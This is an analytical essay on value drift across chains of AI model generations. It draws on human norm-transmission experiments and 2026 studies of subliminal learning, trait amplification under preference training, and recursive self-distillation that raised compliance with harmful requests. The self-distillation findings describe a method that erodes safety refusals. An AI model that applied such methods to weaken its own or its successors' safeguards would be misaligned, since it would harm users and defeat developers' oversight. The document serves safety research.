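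Each handoff may well add both a fixed random error of size c and a random error proportional to the size of the change, which is sC/m when a total change C is split equally over m handoffs. The total variance is then mc² + s²C²/m, which is lowest when m = sC/c. If the proportional error from making the whole change at once would be 10c, the best number of handoffs is ten, with a total error of about 4.5c. A single handoff gives about 10c and 61 handoffs give about 7.9c, so frequent small handoffs are better than one large one but worse than a moderate number. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, analyse a similar trade-off in which weaker models oversee stronger ones in stages. More stages narrow the gap at each one, but every stage has to succeed, so they look for the number of stages that gives the best overall chance of success.

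Small steps also have practical advantages. A model is more likely to understand a successor only slightly more capable than itself, and so to notice errors in the successor's reasoning. When a problem appears, developers have fewer changes to check and lose less by going back to the previous version. A chief executive who changes a company's strategy in small stages has the same advantages.

However, small steps also make each error harder to detect. Imagine that the refusal rate falls by half a percentage point at every handoff and that the developer investigates only if a model scores at least two points below its predecessor. After 61 handoffs, the rate has fallen by about 30 points without an investigation. Comparing each model with the first one would have triggered an investigation at the fourth handoff. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed framework for keeping self-improving models aligned,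 measures drift from the initial model so that noisy changes between cycles do not mask the long-term trend.

Developers could instead test each step more precisely, but this would take many more test cases, because the random error in a test score falls only with the square root of the number of cases. To detect a shift one sixty-first as large with the same reliability, a developer would need roughly 3,700 times as many. Finding no problem in the starting model gives little reassurance either, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found with self-distillation.

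Small steps therefore help most when a developer keeps testing each new model against the original. If each model is compared only with the one before it, errors too small to notice are passed on, and they may not cancel out.

### Where a long chain ends up

The equation with a pull assumes that the pull is toward the intended values. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, work out where a chain of learners ends up when each one learns only from the one before. In their model, a learner hears some utterances, infers what language produced them, and speaks that language to the next learner.

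Each learner is Bayesian and starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible language before the learner has heard anything. After hearing the utterances, the learner raises the probability of the languages that would explain them well and lowers the probability of the others. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of each language in such a chain converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The first learner's language affects the next few learners but is only one piece of evidence, while the prior influences every learner's inference.

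In their example with two languages, the languages agree in half of all cases, the prior probability of the first language is 60%, each learner hears one example, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Each handoff then removes about 60% of the remaining distance to the prior. If the founder speaks the second language, the probability that a learner speaks the first is 36% after one handoff, 50% after two and 59% after five. If the founder speaks the first language, the probability falls toward 60% at the same rate. This is again the equation with a pull, where *a* is about 0.4 and the target is the learners' own prior.

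The number of handoffs therefore determines how soon the chain reaches its endpoint, but doesn't change the endpoint. Five handoffs take ten months in the AI lineage and more than 42 years in the company. In this example, the difference would be hardly noticeable after ten years, because the company would already have covered about two-thirds of the distance. But convergence can be much slower when there is more to learn. According to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the number of generations needed for a language with k yes-or-no features to converge grows at most in proportion to k log k. Going from ten features to a thousand raises that limit by a factor of 300. If values resemble a language with very many features, an AI lineage might get most of the way to its endpoint in a decade, while a company might still be close to where it began.

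In an AI lineage, the prior corresponds to whatever makes some behaviours easier to learn than others, including the architecture, the training method and the base model's data. Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior in a similarly broad way, as all the factors that affect how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis. If those factors favour honesty, a restarting chain would tend to recover from a dishonest generation. If they favour flattery, an honest first model would only delay the drift towards it. A developer concerned about the long run should therefore worry less about perfecting the first model and more about what is easy for every model in the chain to learn.

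The proof depends on conditions that a real lineage may not meet. All learners must share the same prior, but a new base model or chief executive may have a different one. Each learner must also receive only its predecessor's output, but fresh human data or a charter would add outside evidence at every handoff. The chain would then settle at a point that depends on both that evidence and the prior. In a continuing chain, the successor does not start from a common prior.

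The chain must also be able to move from any language to any other. If two languages never agree and speakers never make mistakes, no learner can confuse the two, and every generation speaks the founder's language. A trait, good or bad, might last in the same way if it shows unmistakably in everything a model writes.

The result changes again if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. In the two-language example, the first language then ends up with a probability of about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a mild preference in each learner can become a strong one over the chain. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, can count as a form of this choice. This case may therefore be the better guide to AI lineages, which suggests that they could exaggerate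 their learners' biases.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants learned a mathematical function from examples produced by earlier participants. The chains of participants converged on a result that reflected their own biases. Learning a function is much simpler than adopting an organization's values, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular forecast.

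Selection can also determine what a series of models converges on. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model a system that retrains indefinitely on outputs selected by its owner and then by the public, with each more likely to keep outputs it rates highly. When both rate the same outputs highest, all others decline exponentially until only the shared favourites remain, which the paper calls "consensus collapse". When their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. When they have no favourites in common, the system keeps whichever of the owner's favourites the public rates highest. More frequent rounds bring these outcomes sooner but do not change them. The starting model retains some influence, because the surviving outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the parties disagree,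 no process of this kind can at once preserve what only one of them favours, give both equal influence and be independent of the starting point. Their proofs assume that preferences never change and that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly. The experiments were small. In one, the owner and the public both preferred four-word responses, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, converged on that length within ten rounds.

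### Copying without error

A successor that learns from its predecessor has to make inferences, which can be wrong, but copying a computer file requires no inference. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future, and that institutions based on such AI could pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If this is right, a lineage of AI systems could go through any number of handoffs without drifting.

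The preservation part of the argument relies on digital error correction. Someone might keep three copies of a file, compare them regularly and restore any digit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given digit between comparisons, the chance that two of them corrupt the same digit is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce that chance further. Each comparison also removes the errors it finds, so almost none carry over to the next, and *a* in the equation is practically zero.

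Because a model's weights are digital files, a developer that keeps them and the software to run them can bring back the same model decades later or run a million identical copies. It can also test every later model against the original. A company's board cannot bring back the founder as she was when she started the company to assess her successors.

Developers generally cannot copy the old weights into a new and more capable model if its network has a different size or design, and they have no reliable way to extract a model's values from its weights and insert them into another. They have to convey the values again through documents, examples and ratings, and the new model has to apply them in situations that the old one never faced. Drift can enter at that point even if every file is intact, because successive models could interpret the same charter differently.

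Perfect copying could still reduce drift in new models if the preserved original helped to judge them. The size of the reduction would depend on whether the original could recognize drift in a model more capable than itself. An institution could avoid this difficulty by never replacing the original, but it would then have to do without better models, which a developer with competitors is unlikely to accept.

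Lock-in also has a drawback when the original values are wrong. Error correction preserves a faulty specification as reliably as a sound one. An institution that followed a faulty specification for a million years would have no drift, because its values would still be the ones its founders meant to pass on.

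## What turnover does to norms in human groups

In Griffiths and Kalish's chains, each learner learns from a single predecessor, who then drops out. Organizations mostly replace people one at a time, so a newcomer joins several colleagues who already know how things are done. Social psychologists have reproduced this in the laboratory by giving a small group a norm, replacing its members one by one, and recording how much of the norm is left after all the original members have left.

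### Planted norms

The best-known of these experiments use the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People asked how far it moved have nothing to measure, so they rely heavily on what others in the room say. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell placed confederates, people secretly working for the experimenters, in groups of two to four. The confederates reported movements of 15 to 16 inches, whereas people judging alone reported about 4. After each round of estimates, a new participant replaced one member, until ordinary participants were unwittingly passing the norm on to each other.

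The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate left, but it shrank quickly in every version of the experiment. Jacobs and Campbell explained that each newcomer gave estimates a little lower than those of the people they learned from, and so closer to the natural norm. They had thought that their strongest version, with three confederates in a group of four, might produce a tradition that lasted without visible decline, but it declined too, and the number of confederates made little clear difference. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, attribute the decline to the planted norm itself. Natural estimates ranged from about 1 to 7 inches, while the confederates' estimates stayed within a single inch, far above that range.

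MacNeil and Sherif repeated the experiment with planted ranges as wide as the natural one. Boys aged 16 to 19 sat in groups of four, and each gave 30 estimates aloud per generation. Some groups formed their own norm. In others, three confederates gave estimates centred on either 12 or 18 inches and left one by one over the first three generations. Eight generations of ordinary participants followed. The table gives the average estimate in inches and the share of estimates that still fell within the planted range.

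| Generation without confederates | No planted norm | Planted norm of 9–15 inches | Planted norm of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.2 (91%) | 15.9 (63%) |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10.6 (83%) | 13.1 (28%) |
| 4 | 4.1 | 9.9 (72%) | 8.2 (5%) |
| 6 | 5.0 | 8.2 (37%) | 7.0 (1%) |
| 8 | 4.6 | 7.3 (27%) | 6.5 (2%) |

If the longest-serving member always left first, nobody in the fourth of these generations had sat with a confederate. Yet 72% of that generation's estimates still fell between 9 and 15 inches. The more extreme norm had almost disappeared by then. A norm can therefore outlast everyone who met the people who introduced it, but it lasts much longer if it is close to what newcomers would do anyway.

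The planted norms decayed toward the natural one, much as Griffiths and Kalish's chains converge on the learners' prior. On average, each handoff preserved about 88% of the moderate norm's distance from the natural norm and about 77% of the extreme norm's. Each handoff replaced a quarter of the group, so a complete turnover preserved roughly 59% and 35% of those distances. These figures are rough because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition.

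The generations were five minutes apart, so the passage of years can't explain the decay. That seems to favour measuring decay by the number of handoffs. But a group of four made 120 more estimates in every generation, and no group kept the same four people throughout, so the norm might have faded partly because participants had more practice at the task, regardless of turnover.

Decay toward the natural norm doesn't mean a group has corrected its error, either. The light never moved, so the groups that settled on 4 or 5 inches were also wrong.

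### Difficult practices and official ones

How long a practice survives also depends on how hard it is to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment in which Weick and Gilfillan had groups of three play a number game. Without communicating, each player chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. Players could use at least 25 procedures to do this. The experimenters assigned each group either an easy procedure or a complicated one, then replaced one player at a time for 11 generations, explaining the procedure to every newcomer.

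Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though other procedures would have been just as easy. So turnover alone didn't make the players change what they did, but giving newcomers official instructions wasn't enough to preserve an inconvenient rule. If the same is true of AI models, the requirements most at risk over many handoffs are those that get in the way of finishing a task, such as asking for permission first.

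English spelling is a counterexample. MacNeil and Sherif trace its rules largely to Norman-French scribes who wrote English words by French conventions, and people still follow these awkward rules centuries later. Perhaps difficulty matters less when nobody can switch alone. A writer who adopts simpler spellings looks careless, whereas three players can adopt a simpler procedure together.

A norm may also last longer if people think it belongs to a job rather than to a person. *The Role of Institutionalization* (Zucker, 1977) used the autokinetic task to compare three degrees of institutionalization. At the highest degree, the experimenters presented the task as an office in an organization. More institutionalized norms were more uniform from one generation to the next, lasted longer and were harder to change. Zucker (1987) later defined an institution as something that people experience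 as a rule-like fact outside themselves and that is part of a formal structure that does not depend on who occupies it. A newcomer has less reason to depart from an estimate that seems to come with the job than from a stranger's guess, which would protect bad norms as well as good ones.

Norms about a point of light are very different from an organization's values. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge that their participants had little personal stake in the task, and that political and religious attitudes can persist for generations even after they stop being useful. Values that people care about may therefore erode more slowly under turnover than the norms in these experiments did.

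### When newcomers improve what an organization knows

Groups can also improve from one generation to the next. In *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen found that groups of adults accumulated learning over several generations of learners. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) uses a computer simulation to explain how an organization can benefit from newcomers even when they know less than the people they replace.

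In March's simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. The organization has 50 members, who start with random beliefs about each fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. It also has a code, which stands for the official beliefs in its rules, norms and procedures. The code starts at 0 for every fact.

In every period, if the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p₁, the socialization rate. The organization also revises the code based on the members who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ measures how readily the code changes and k is the number of these members who disagree with it minus the number who don't. With p₂ at 0.5 and k at 3, this probability is 87.5%.

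If nobody leaves, members and the organization's code converge until they agree about everything, including some falsehoods, and learning stops. Faster socialization makes this happen sooner and leaves the organization with less knowledge. Members benefit from adopting the code because it is more accurate than the average member's beliefs. But the code can improve only through people who disagree with it, and fast socialization soon leaves few of them.

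March then lets each member leave with probability p₃ in each period and replaces them with someone who has random beliefs. If p₃ is 0.1, about five of the 50 members leave each period, and the average stay is ten periods. March measured the code's accuracy after 20 periods, averaged over 80 runs. With fast socialization (p₁ = 0.9), moderate turnover made the code more accurate. With slow socialization, turnover only made it less accurate. The average newcomer knew less than the person they replaced, but the gains came from occasional newcomers who were right where the code was wrong.

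Later models support part of this. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds more features of real organizations to the simulation and finds that a low level of turnover still helps and offsets the harm from strong socialization. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from each other and include tacit knowledge, which no code can record. They report that their results both extend and qualify March's conclusions. Tacit knowledge is one reason turnover might do more harm than March's model implies, since departing members can take it with them.

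March's result needs care when applied to drift, because his model measures accuracy and has no founder whose beliefs the organization is supposed to preserve. When a newcomer corrects the code, the organization drifts from what it would otherwise have passed on, but the change is welcome.

The benefit also depends on the rule that only members more accurate than the code can change it. Without that filter, newcomers with random beliefs would mostly add noise. Researchers can score factual accuracy, at least in a simulation, but it is much less clear how anyone would judge which of two models has better values.

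March adds that turnover would do much less for exploration if the organization recruited people whose beliefs were already close to the code. An AI model trained on its predecessor's outputs resembles such a recruit. Frequent handoffs between such models may therefore cause the copying errors that come with turnover without adding much of the diversity that makes it useful.

### What holds a norm in place

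In the laboratory groups of four, three members stayed at every handoff, and a company that changes its chief executive usually keeps most of its directors, managers and staff. MacNeil and Sherif give an example of newcomers arriving in large numbers. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The old soldiers imposed this custom on the first conscripts with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still followed it. Besides the influx of conscripts, MacNeil and Sherif suggest that the custom faded because soldiers had a better chance of becoming officers themselves and because civilian English had no similar custom.

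It seems plausible that replacing people gradually slows drift, but none of the experiments compares this with replacing the whole group at once. Jacobs and Campbell came closest by varying the number of confederates. With three instead of one, ordinary participants spent more generations alongside someone who held the norm firmly, but the norm still decayed. Overlap alone may do little to preserve a norm that each newcomer is inclined to weaken.

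The interests of those who stay also matter. *Tradition in Organizations* calls the people around a tradition its custodians, and proposes to explain why traditions last or change by looking at the custodians' perspectives, interests and power. A board that outlasts three chief executives can hold each of them to the founder's principles, or it can drop a principle that has become expensive to follow.

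Written rules don't leave with the people who wrote them, but organizations revise them. Levitt and March (1988) describe organizational learning as routines changing with experience, depending on how people interpret the past and especially on whether results met their targets. A company that missed its sales targets for two years could blame its safety rule, rightly or wrongly, and change it without any change of leader.

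Time is another safeguard, because over eight years a board sees how a leader behaves in good and bad markets and can intervene while that leader is still in charge.

### Drift during a long tenure

Long tenures reduce the number of handoffs, but an organization can drift between them. March simulates a version of this drift by giving each of 30 facts about the world a 2% chance of reversing per period, so that roughly one fact changes every two periods. Without turnover, the code becomes more accurate at first but later falls to chance accuracy. The members agree with each other and with the code, and none of them observes reality directly, so nobody corrects beliefs that have become false. With 10% turnover per period, the code stays moderately accurate throughout.

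The beliefs in this example stay the same while the world changes, so strictly speaking they don't drift. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the founders wanted to preserve. It is a success if the group keeps its commitment to honesty, but holding on to an old belief about which products are safe may be dangerous.

People's values can change too. MacNeil and Sherif cite Newcomb's research on students at Bennington College, where a community steeped in New Deal politics changed the students' norms and values. A chief executive who spends ten years among the same directors and investors could plausibly change similarly. But Georgakakis, Souitaris and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Ideological Regimes*, cite the common view that a person's political ideology is stable over time. If that view is right, large shifts in a company's leadership values would tend to come with a new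 leader rather than during a tenure.

Georgakakis and colleagues studied 2,286 changes of chief executive at S&P 1500 companies between 2002 and 2015, measuring how far apart the predecessor and successor were on a scale from conservative to liberal. They argue that these differences probably play little part in the choice of a successor, because values are hard to observe. In their account, the predecessor's values continue to shape the organization for some time, and a successor with different values has to work against them, which makes the job harder and an early departure more likely. They expected a stronger effect where the predecessor stayed on as chair, and a weaker one where the rest of the executive team shared the new leader's ideology.

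A link between ideology and early departures might have other causes, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 253 managers from publicly traded American companies. They conclude that a change of ideology increases the demands of the job, and that these demands lead to early departures.

Organizations seem to resist drift even when nobody tries to prevent it. Colleagues keep working as they did under the previous leader, and a successor who wants something else may give up or be forced out. But an early departure brings another handoff, with its own risk of drift. Data on departures also can't show whether a company's values changed while the new leader was there, and political ideology is only one part of what a founder might want to pass on.

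### Which of these features an AI lineage has

Between updates, a model without long-term memory doesn't gradually change its values as a person in office might. It can still become outdated, like the organizational code in March's simulation, and frequent replacement helps prevent that.

Written rules, such as Claude's constitution, are the feature that AI lineages most clearly share with organizations. The number game is a reason not to rely on the text alone, and to begin testing with the requirements that make a model's tasks harder.

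AI lineages have fewer independent colleagues than human groups do. Anthropic runs thousands of agents at once, but instances with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so in March's model they are closer to one member than to thousands. If the developer switches all of them to a new model on the same day, the whole group except the human staff changes at once.

A developer could stagger the handoffs instead. Suppose four models have separate roles in producing the next one: writing training data, ranking responses, evaluating checkpoints and monitoring agents. If the developer replaced one of the four every 60 days, each would keep its role for 240 days, and every new model would work alongside three established ones, as in the laboratory groups. The drawback is that older and less capable models would evaluate newer ones. Jacobs and Campbell's results also suggest that the norm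 could still decay, though more slowly, if every new model tends to weaken it.

Two months is a short time to observe a successor. Developers can partly compensate by running thousands of tests in parallel, but tests don't replace years of seeing how a leader copes with unplanned events.

Developers can, however, store the old model for comparison, and it has no influence on its successor unless they give it a role. A chief executive who stays on as chair has interests and allies, and may obstruct a successor who is right.

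MacNeil and Sherif's results show, in human groups, why the comparison should go back further than the latest predecessor. In their groups with the moderate norm, the average estimate fell by 3.9 inches over seven handoffs. In the groups with no planted norm, the average moved up or down by as much as 1.4 inches between neighbouring generations, and only one of the seven steps was larger than that. An observer who compared each generation only with the previous one would have had little reason to suspect a trend until the sixth generation, when nearly two-thirds of the estimates were already outside the planted range.

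## What happens to traits passed down a chain of language models

Observing ten successive chief executives would take about 85 years at the average S&P 1500 tenure, but a researcher can train ten generations of a small language model on one rented processor. Three research groups ran such chains in 2026. In their results, traits did anything from fading slowly to growing rapidly, and much of the difference comes from how the groups trained each generation.

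### A preference passed on through numbers

A model can acquire a trait from training data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a teacher model a preference, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student acquired the preference, provided the two models had the same base model or already behaved alike. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward imitating the teacher cannot move the student away from it, whatever the data. A student that learns to write numbers as its teacher does may therefore become more like the teacher in other respects.

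Those experiments stopped after one handoff. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the chain to generation ten. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 90 short answers that all named the owl. This first model then continued 30,000 number sequences. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and had it write the next set of numbers. They repeated this procedure for each later generation, so only the first model was trained on text about owls. They ran three of these restarting chains, in which every generation began from the same base model.

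Each model answered 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers, and the first model in each chain always did. The share of answers naming an owl fell to 55.6% after one handoff and to 21.1% at generation ten.

Vo and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from its input at each layer. Fine-tuning on owls had shifted the activations in a particular direction, and the researchers measured how far each later model's activations had moved from the base model's in that direction. For each chain, they calculated the direction from the other two chains, so that it didn't depend on the models being measured. By this measure, the models kept about 75% of the original shift after one handoff and about 57% after ten.

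Ten handoffs removed almost four-fifths of the owl trait from the models' behaviour, bringing the lineage most of the way back to the base model. At one handoff every 60 days, that would take about 20 months. Such a loss would be good if the trait were a bad habit, but bad if it were a value the developer wanted to keep.

The three chains are not a random sample, and first models that named an owl equally often could differ greatly in how well they passed on the preference. The researchers trained eight first models that differed only in their random seed. All eight named an owl every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and two of the three chains began with models chosen because their share was high. In a separate chain, the first model answered mostly in words, only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter, and the preference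 did not carry over. Cutting a successful chain's data to 444 examples had a similar effect, reducing the share of answers that named an owl from 37% to 4% on another set of questions.

Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is. In these experiments, fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power. According to Vo and colleagues, one research group found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights and called it an artifact of training only the added ones. Another group also found the effect reliably only when training the added weights, but interpreted that as a clue to how the effect works.

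### Why the later handoffs cost less

The first handoff retained 55.6% of the preference. If every later handoff had retained the same share, only 0.3% would have remained at generation ten, instead of 21.1%.

That first handoff was unusual because it replaced text about owls with numbers. But retention kept rising afterwards, when every handoff used the same kind of data. With each handoff, the share of answers naming an owl fell to about 86% of its previous value between generations one and five, and to about 93% between generations five and ten. Retention of the internal shift rose from 95.5% to 98.5% per handoff.

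One possible cause is that parts of a trait fade at different speeds. Suppose half of it retains 70% per handoff and the other half 98%. The whole trait retains 84% at the first handoff but nearly 94% of what is left at the sixth, because little of the faster-fading half remains by then. The owl data are weak evidence for this. At generation one, each chain's model named an owl at least once on 15 to 18 of the 20 questions, but at generation ten it did so on only six to nine. On those six to nine questions, the preference faded more slowly than it would have if it had faded evenly across all 20.

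The internal measure closely follows a curve that falls by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations, and it predicted the next three to within half a percentage point. If it held for the 61 handoffs of a ten-year lineage, about 47% of the original shift would remain. If each generation after the tenth instead kept 98.5% of the shift in the one before, only 27% would remain. Ten generations are too few to show which is right, or whether the behaviour eventually disappears. A curve that levels off at around 23% fits the behaviour slightly better than one that falls to zero, but each of the ten points depends on the one before.

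### A trait that appeared only under familiar instructions

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Every model in the owl chains had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and the tests described so far used the same one. When Vo and colleagues removed it, none of the generation-ten models' 180 answers named an owl. With a prompt telling the models they were ChatGPT, three of 180 answers did.

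With no system prompt, the internal shift was still present at about 27% of the first models' level, and it pointed the same way on every question. The researchers then took the difference in activations between a generation-ten model and the original model and added it to the original model's activations while it was answering. With no system prompt, the original model named an owl in 19% of its answers, although the generation-ten models named none. The same procedure with a model from a chain without a planted preference produced no answers naming an owl.

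According to the paper, the simplest explanation is that the preference had become tied to the training context. The trait depended on context after a single handoff, and still did after nine more. When the system prompt was missing, the first models, which had trained on text about owls, named an owl in at least three-quarters of their answers, while the generation-one models did so in only two of 180.

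The internal measure has limited use for an evaluator who does not know which trait to look for. The researchers could build it only because they still had the first models. A decoy direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings, so a positive reading does not identify the trait.

### Seven traits and three ways of training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits under three training methods. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits they introduced were flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious faith in luck, a mystical tone they call "bliss", gloom about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. Another AI model scored each generation's answers for the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as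 amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model.

Under two of the methods, each generation learned to imitate its predecessor's outputs, which were chat answers in one method and free-standing documents in the other. Nearly all of these chains restarted from the original model each generation, and the traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough examples per generation, the bliss trait stayed roughly level for at least 20 cycles. A trait grew in 12 of the 270 trials with documents, or about 4%.

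In the exceptions, where a trait grew, the growth often disappeared when the setup changed. Faith in luck grew in a chain whose first model had trained on 24 examples, but collapsed when the researchers used 26. They also used new random seeds to repeat the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of the 170 runs that kept the original first model, but in only one of the 170 that retrained it. In the clearest cases with documents, the trait grew when each generation trained on 30 documents but not when it trained on 50. A sample of 30 could easily contain an unusual number of extreme documents by chance, so this growth may reflect luck more than a tendency of the method.

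As a trait grew stronger, it also tended to damage the models. One chain of models that believed in luck ended up answering almost entirely in emojis. Roe and colleagues see this damage as a natural deterrent to amplification, and a developer would be unlikely to release such a model.

The third method, *direct preference optimization*, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newer model better. Most of these were continuing chains, in which each generation started from its predecessor's weights.

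Here traits grew reliably. Bliss increased strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and misalignment only slightly. Faith in luck increased under most settings and sometimes reached an extreme. The answers generally stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter, so incoherence was less of a safeguard than under imitation. Roe and colleagues consider this their most worrying result, because a model could become noticeably more biased while still seeming to work. They think flattery is likely to grow this way outside the laboratory, since users may keep preferring answers that agree with them.

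When the researchers restarted each cycle from the original model but otherwise trained the same way, growth mostly disappeared. It occurred only when they combined a large set of answer pairs with a learning rate that did not decline during training, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

Carrying the weights over was not enough to make traits grow more often in continuing chains than in restarting ones. Roe and colleagues found this when they ran continuing chains that learned by imitation. Those trained on documents showed no significant growth in traits. For chat answers, they repeated experiments in which hopelessness had grown, using the same first models. Hopelessness grew again in 16 of 30 continuing chains and in 20 of 30 restarting ones.

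### Harmless cues and rising compliance

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not plant a trait at the start, as researchers had in the owl and persona experiments. They took two open models with about 14 billion weights each, Phi-4 and Qwen3, and collected 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. They then applied the recursive self-distillation described at the start, which trains a model to answer without a cue as it would have answered with one. The cues included the word "Excellent" and the remark "I like Owls".

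When the researchers attached either cue to test questions, the original models' compliance with harmful requests stayed the same or fell.

The main test used 440 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, none of which were among the 20 training requests. Before training, Phi-4 complied with 26% of them and Qwen3 with 31%. After training with "Excellent", Phi-4 complied with 94% and Qwen3 with 97%. In those runs, the model wrote the practice answers with the cue in view. When it wrote them without the cue, compliance reached only 47% to 57%.

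These figures are close to the worst case. The researchers saved several versions of each model during training, discarded those that produced too much gibberish, and reported the remaining version that scored as most harmful on a separate set of questions. A developer who stopped training earlier would have had a safer model.

A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user instructed to be positive and accept refusals. In some runs, the user commented on each answer after reading it, and so initially praised Qwen3 for refusing. Qwen3's compliance nevertheless rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In other runs, the user commented before Qwen3 answered and mentioned only how it liked explanations presented. In those runs, compliance reached as much as 64%.

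The controls show that repetition is essential. When the researchers froze the teacher at the original model, so that the student kept learning from the same 20 safe answers, compliance did not rise. Fine-tuning the original models directly on those answers slightly reduced compliance. The cue also mattered. With "Do not help with my request", compliance did not rise, and in some cases fell.

The choice of training prompts also mattered. Compliance did not rise with randomly chosen harmless prompts, but it rose to as much as 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4 with harmless prompts the researchers had selected. They estimated how strongly training on each candidate prompt would push the model toward the answers of an already misaligned model, and kept those with the strongest effect. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a collection by accident. Mixing random harmless prompts with harmful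 ones gave little protection. When five of the 20 training prompts were harmful, compliance rose to between 72% and 90% in three of four experiments and fell to 14% in the fourth.

The misaligned models were as good as before at school mathematics and following instructions, so the deterrent that Roe and colleagues describe was missing, at least for a while. With further training, these models broke down too, for example by repeating the cue.

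Researchers do not fully understand how harmless cues and safe answers combine to produce a harmful model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, that training builds this change into the model, and that the cue then adds to it in the next round. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects those first words, where a refusal usually begins, so a modest shift there could be enough to undo that training. The measurements fit this account, as the models moved further from the original during training and most of the difference was in the opening words. The researchers call the account a hypothesis, and it does not explain why some cues have the effect and others do not.

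### Fixed and moving targets

Two things differ among these chains: the weights from which each round starts, and the behaviour that the training aims at.

| Chain | Each round starts from | Training aims at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, numbers | The original model | The predecessor's outputs | Slow fading |
| Roe and colleagues, chat answers and documents | The original model | The predecessor's outputs | Mostly fading or steady |
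| Roe and colleagues, documents | The latest model | The predecessor's outputs | No significant growth |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | The original model | More like the predecessor, less like the original | Mostly no growth |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | The latest model | More like the predecessor, less like the original | Growth, strong for some traits |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, frozen teacher | The latest model | The original model's answers with the cue | No rise |
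| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, updated teacher | The latest model | The latest model's answers with the cue | Rise from 26% to 94% and from 31% to 97% |

Traits grew reliably only where the weights carried over and each round also pushed the model beyond its current behaviour. In plain imitation, nothing pushes a student that copies answers scoring 40 for faith in luck to score 50. But a student that learns to prefer answers scoring 40 to answers scoring 10 also learns that more is better, and may score above 40.

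The cue has a similar effect if the explanation based on first words is right. Suppose the cue shifts the model's answers by one unit. A student with a frozen teacher moves one unit and then stops, because its answers now match those the teacher gives with the cue. If the student becomes the new teacher after each round, the cue moves the target another unit ahead every time.

Starting again from the original model also limits growth, because one round of training can move that model only so far, however extreme the preferred answers have become. In the equation with a pull, the owl chains had an *a* below 1 at every handoff, whereas the chains with growth behaved as if *a* were about 1 or more and the errors all pointed the same way.

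Preference training usually limits drift by penalizing a model for moving too far from a reference model. Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference. In the continuing chains, the reference therefore changed every cycle, so the penalty limited drift within each cycle but not total drift across the chain. Comparing each model only with its predecessor has the same weakness.

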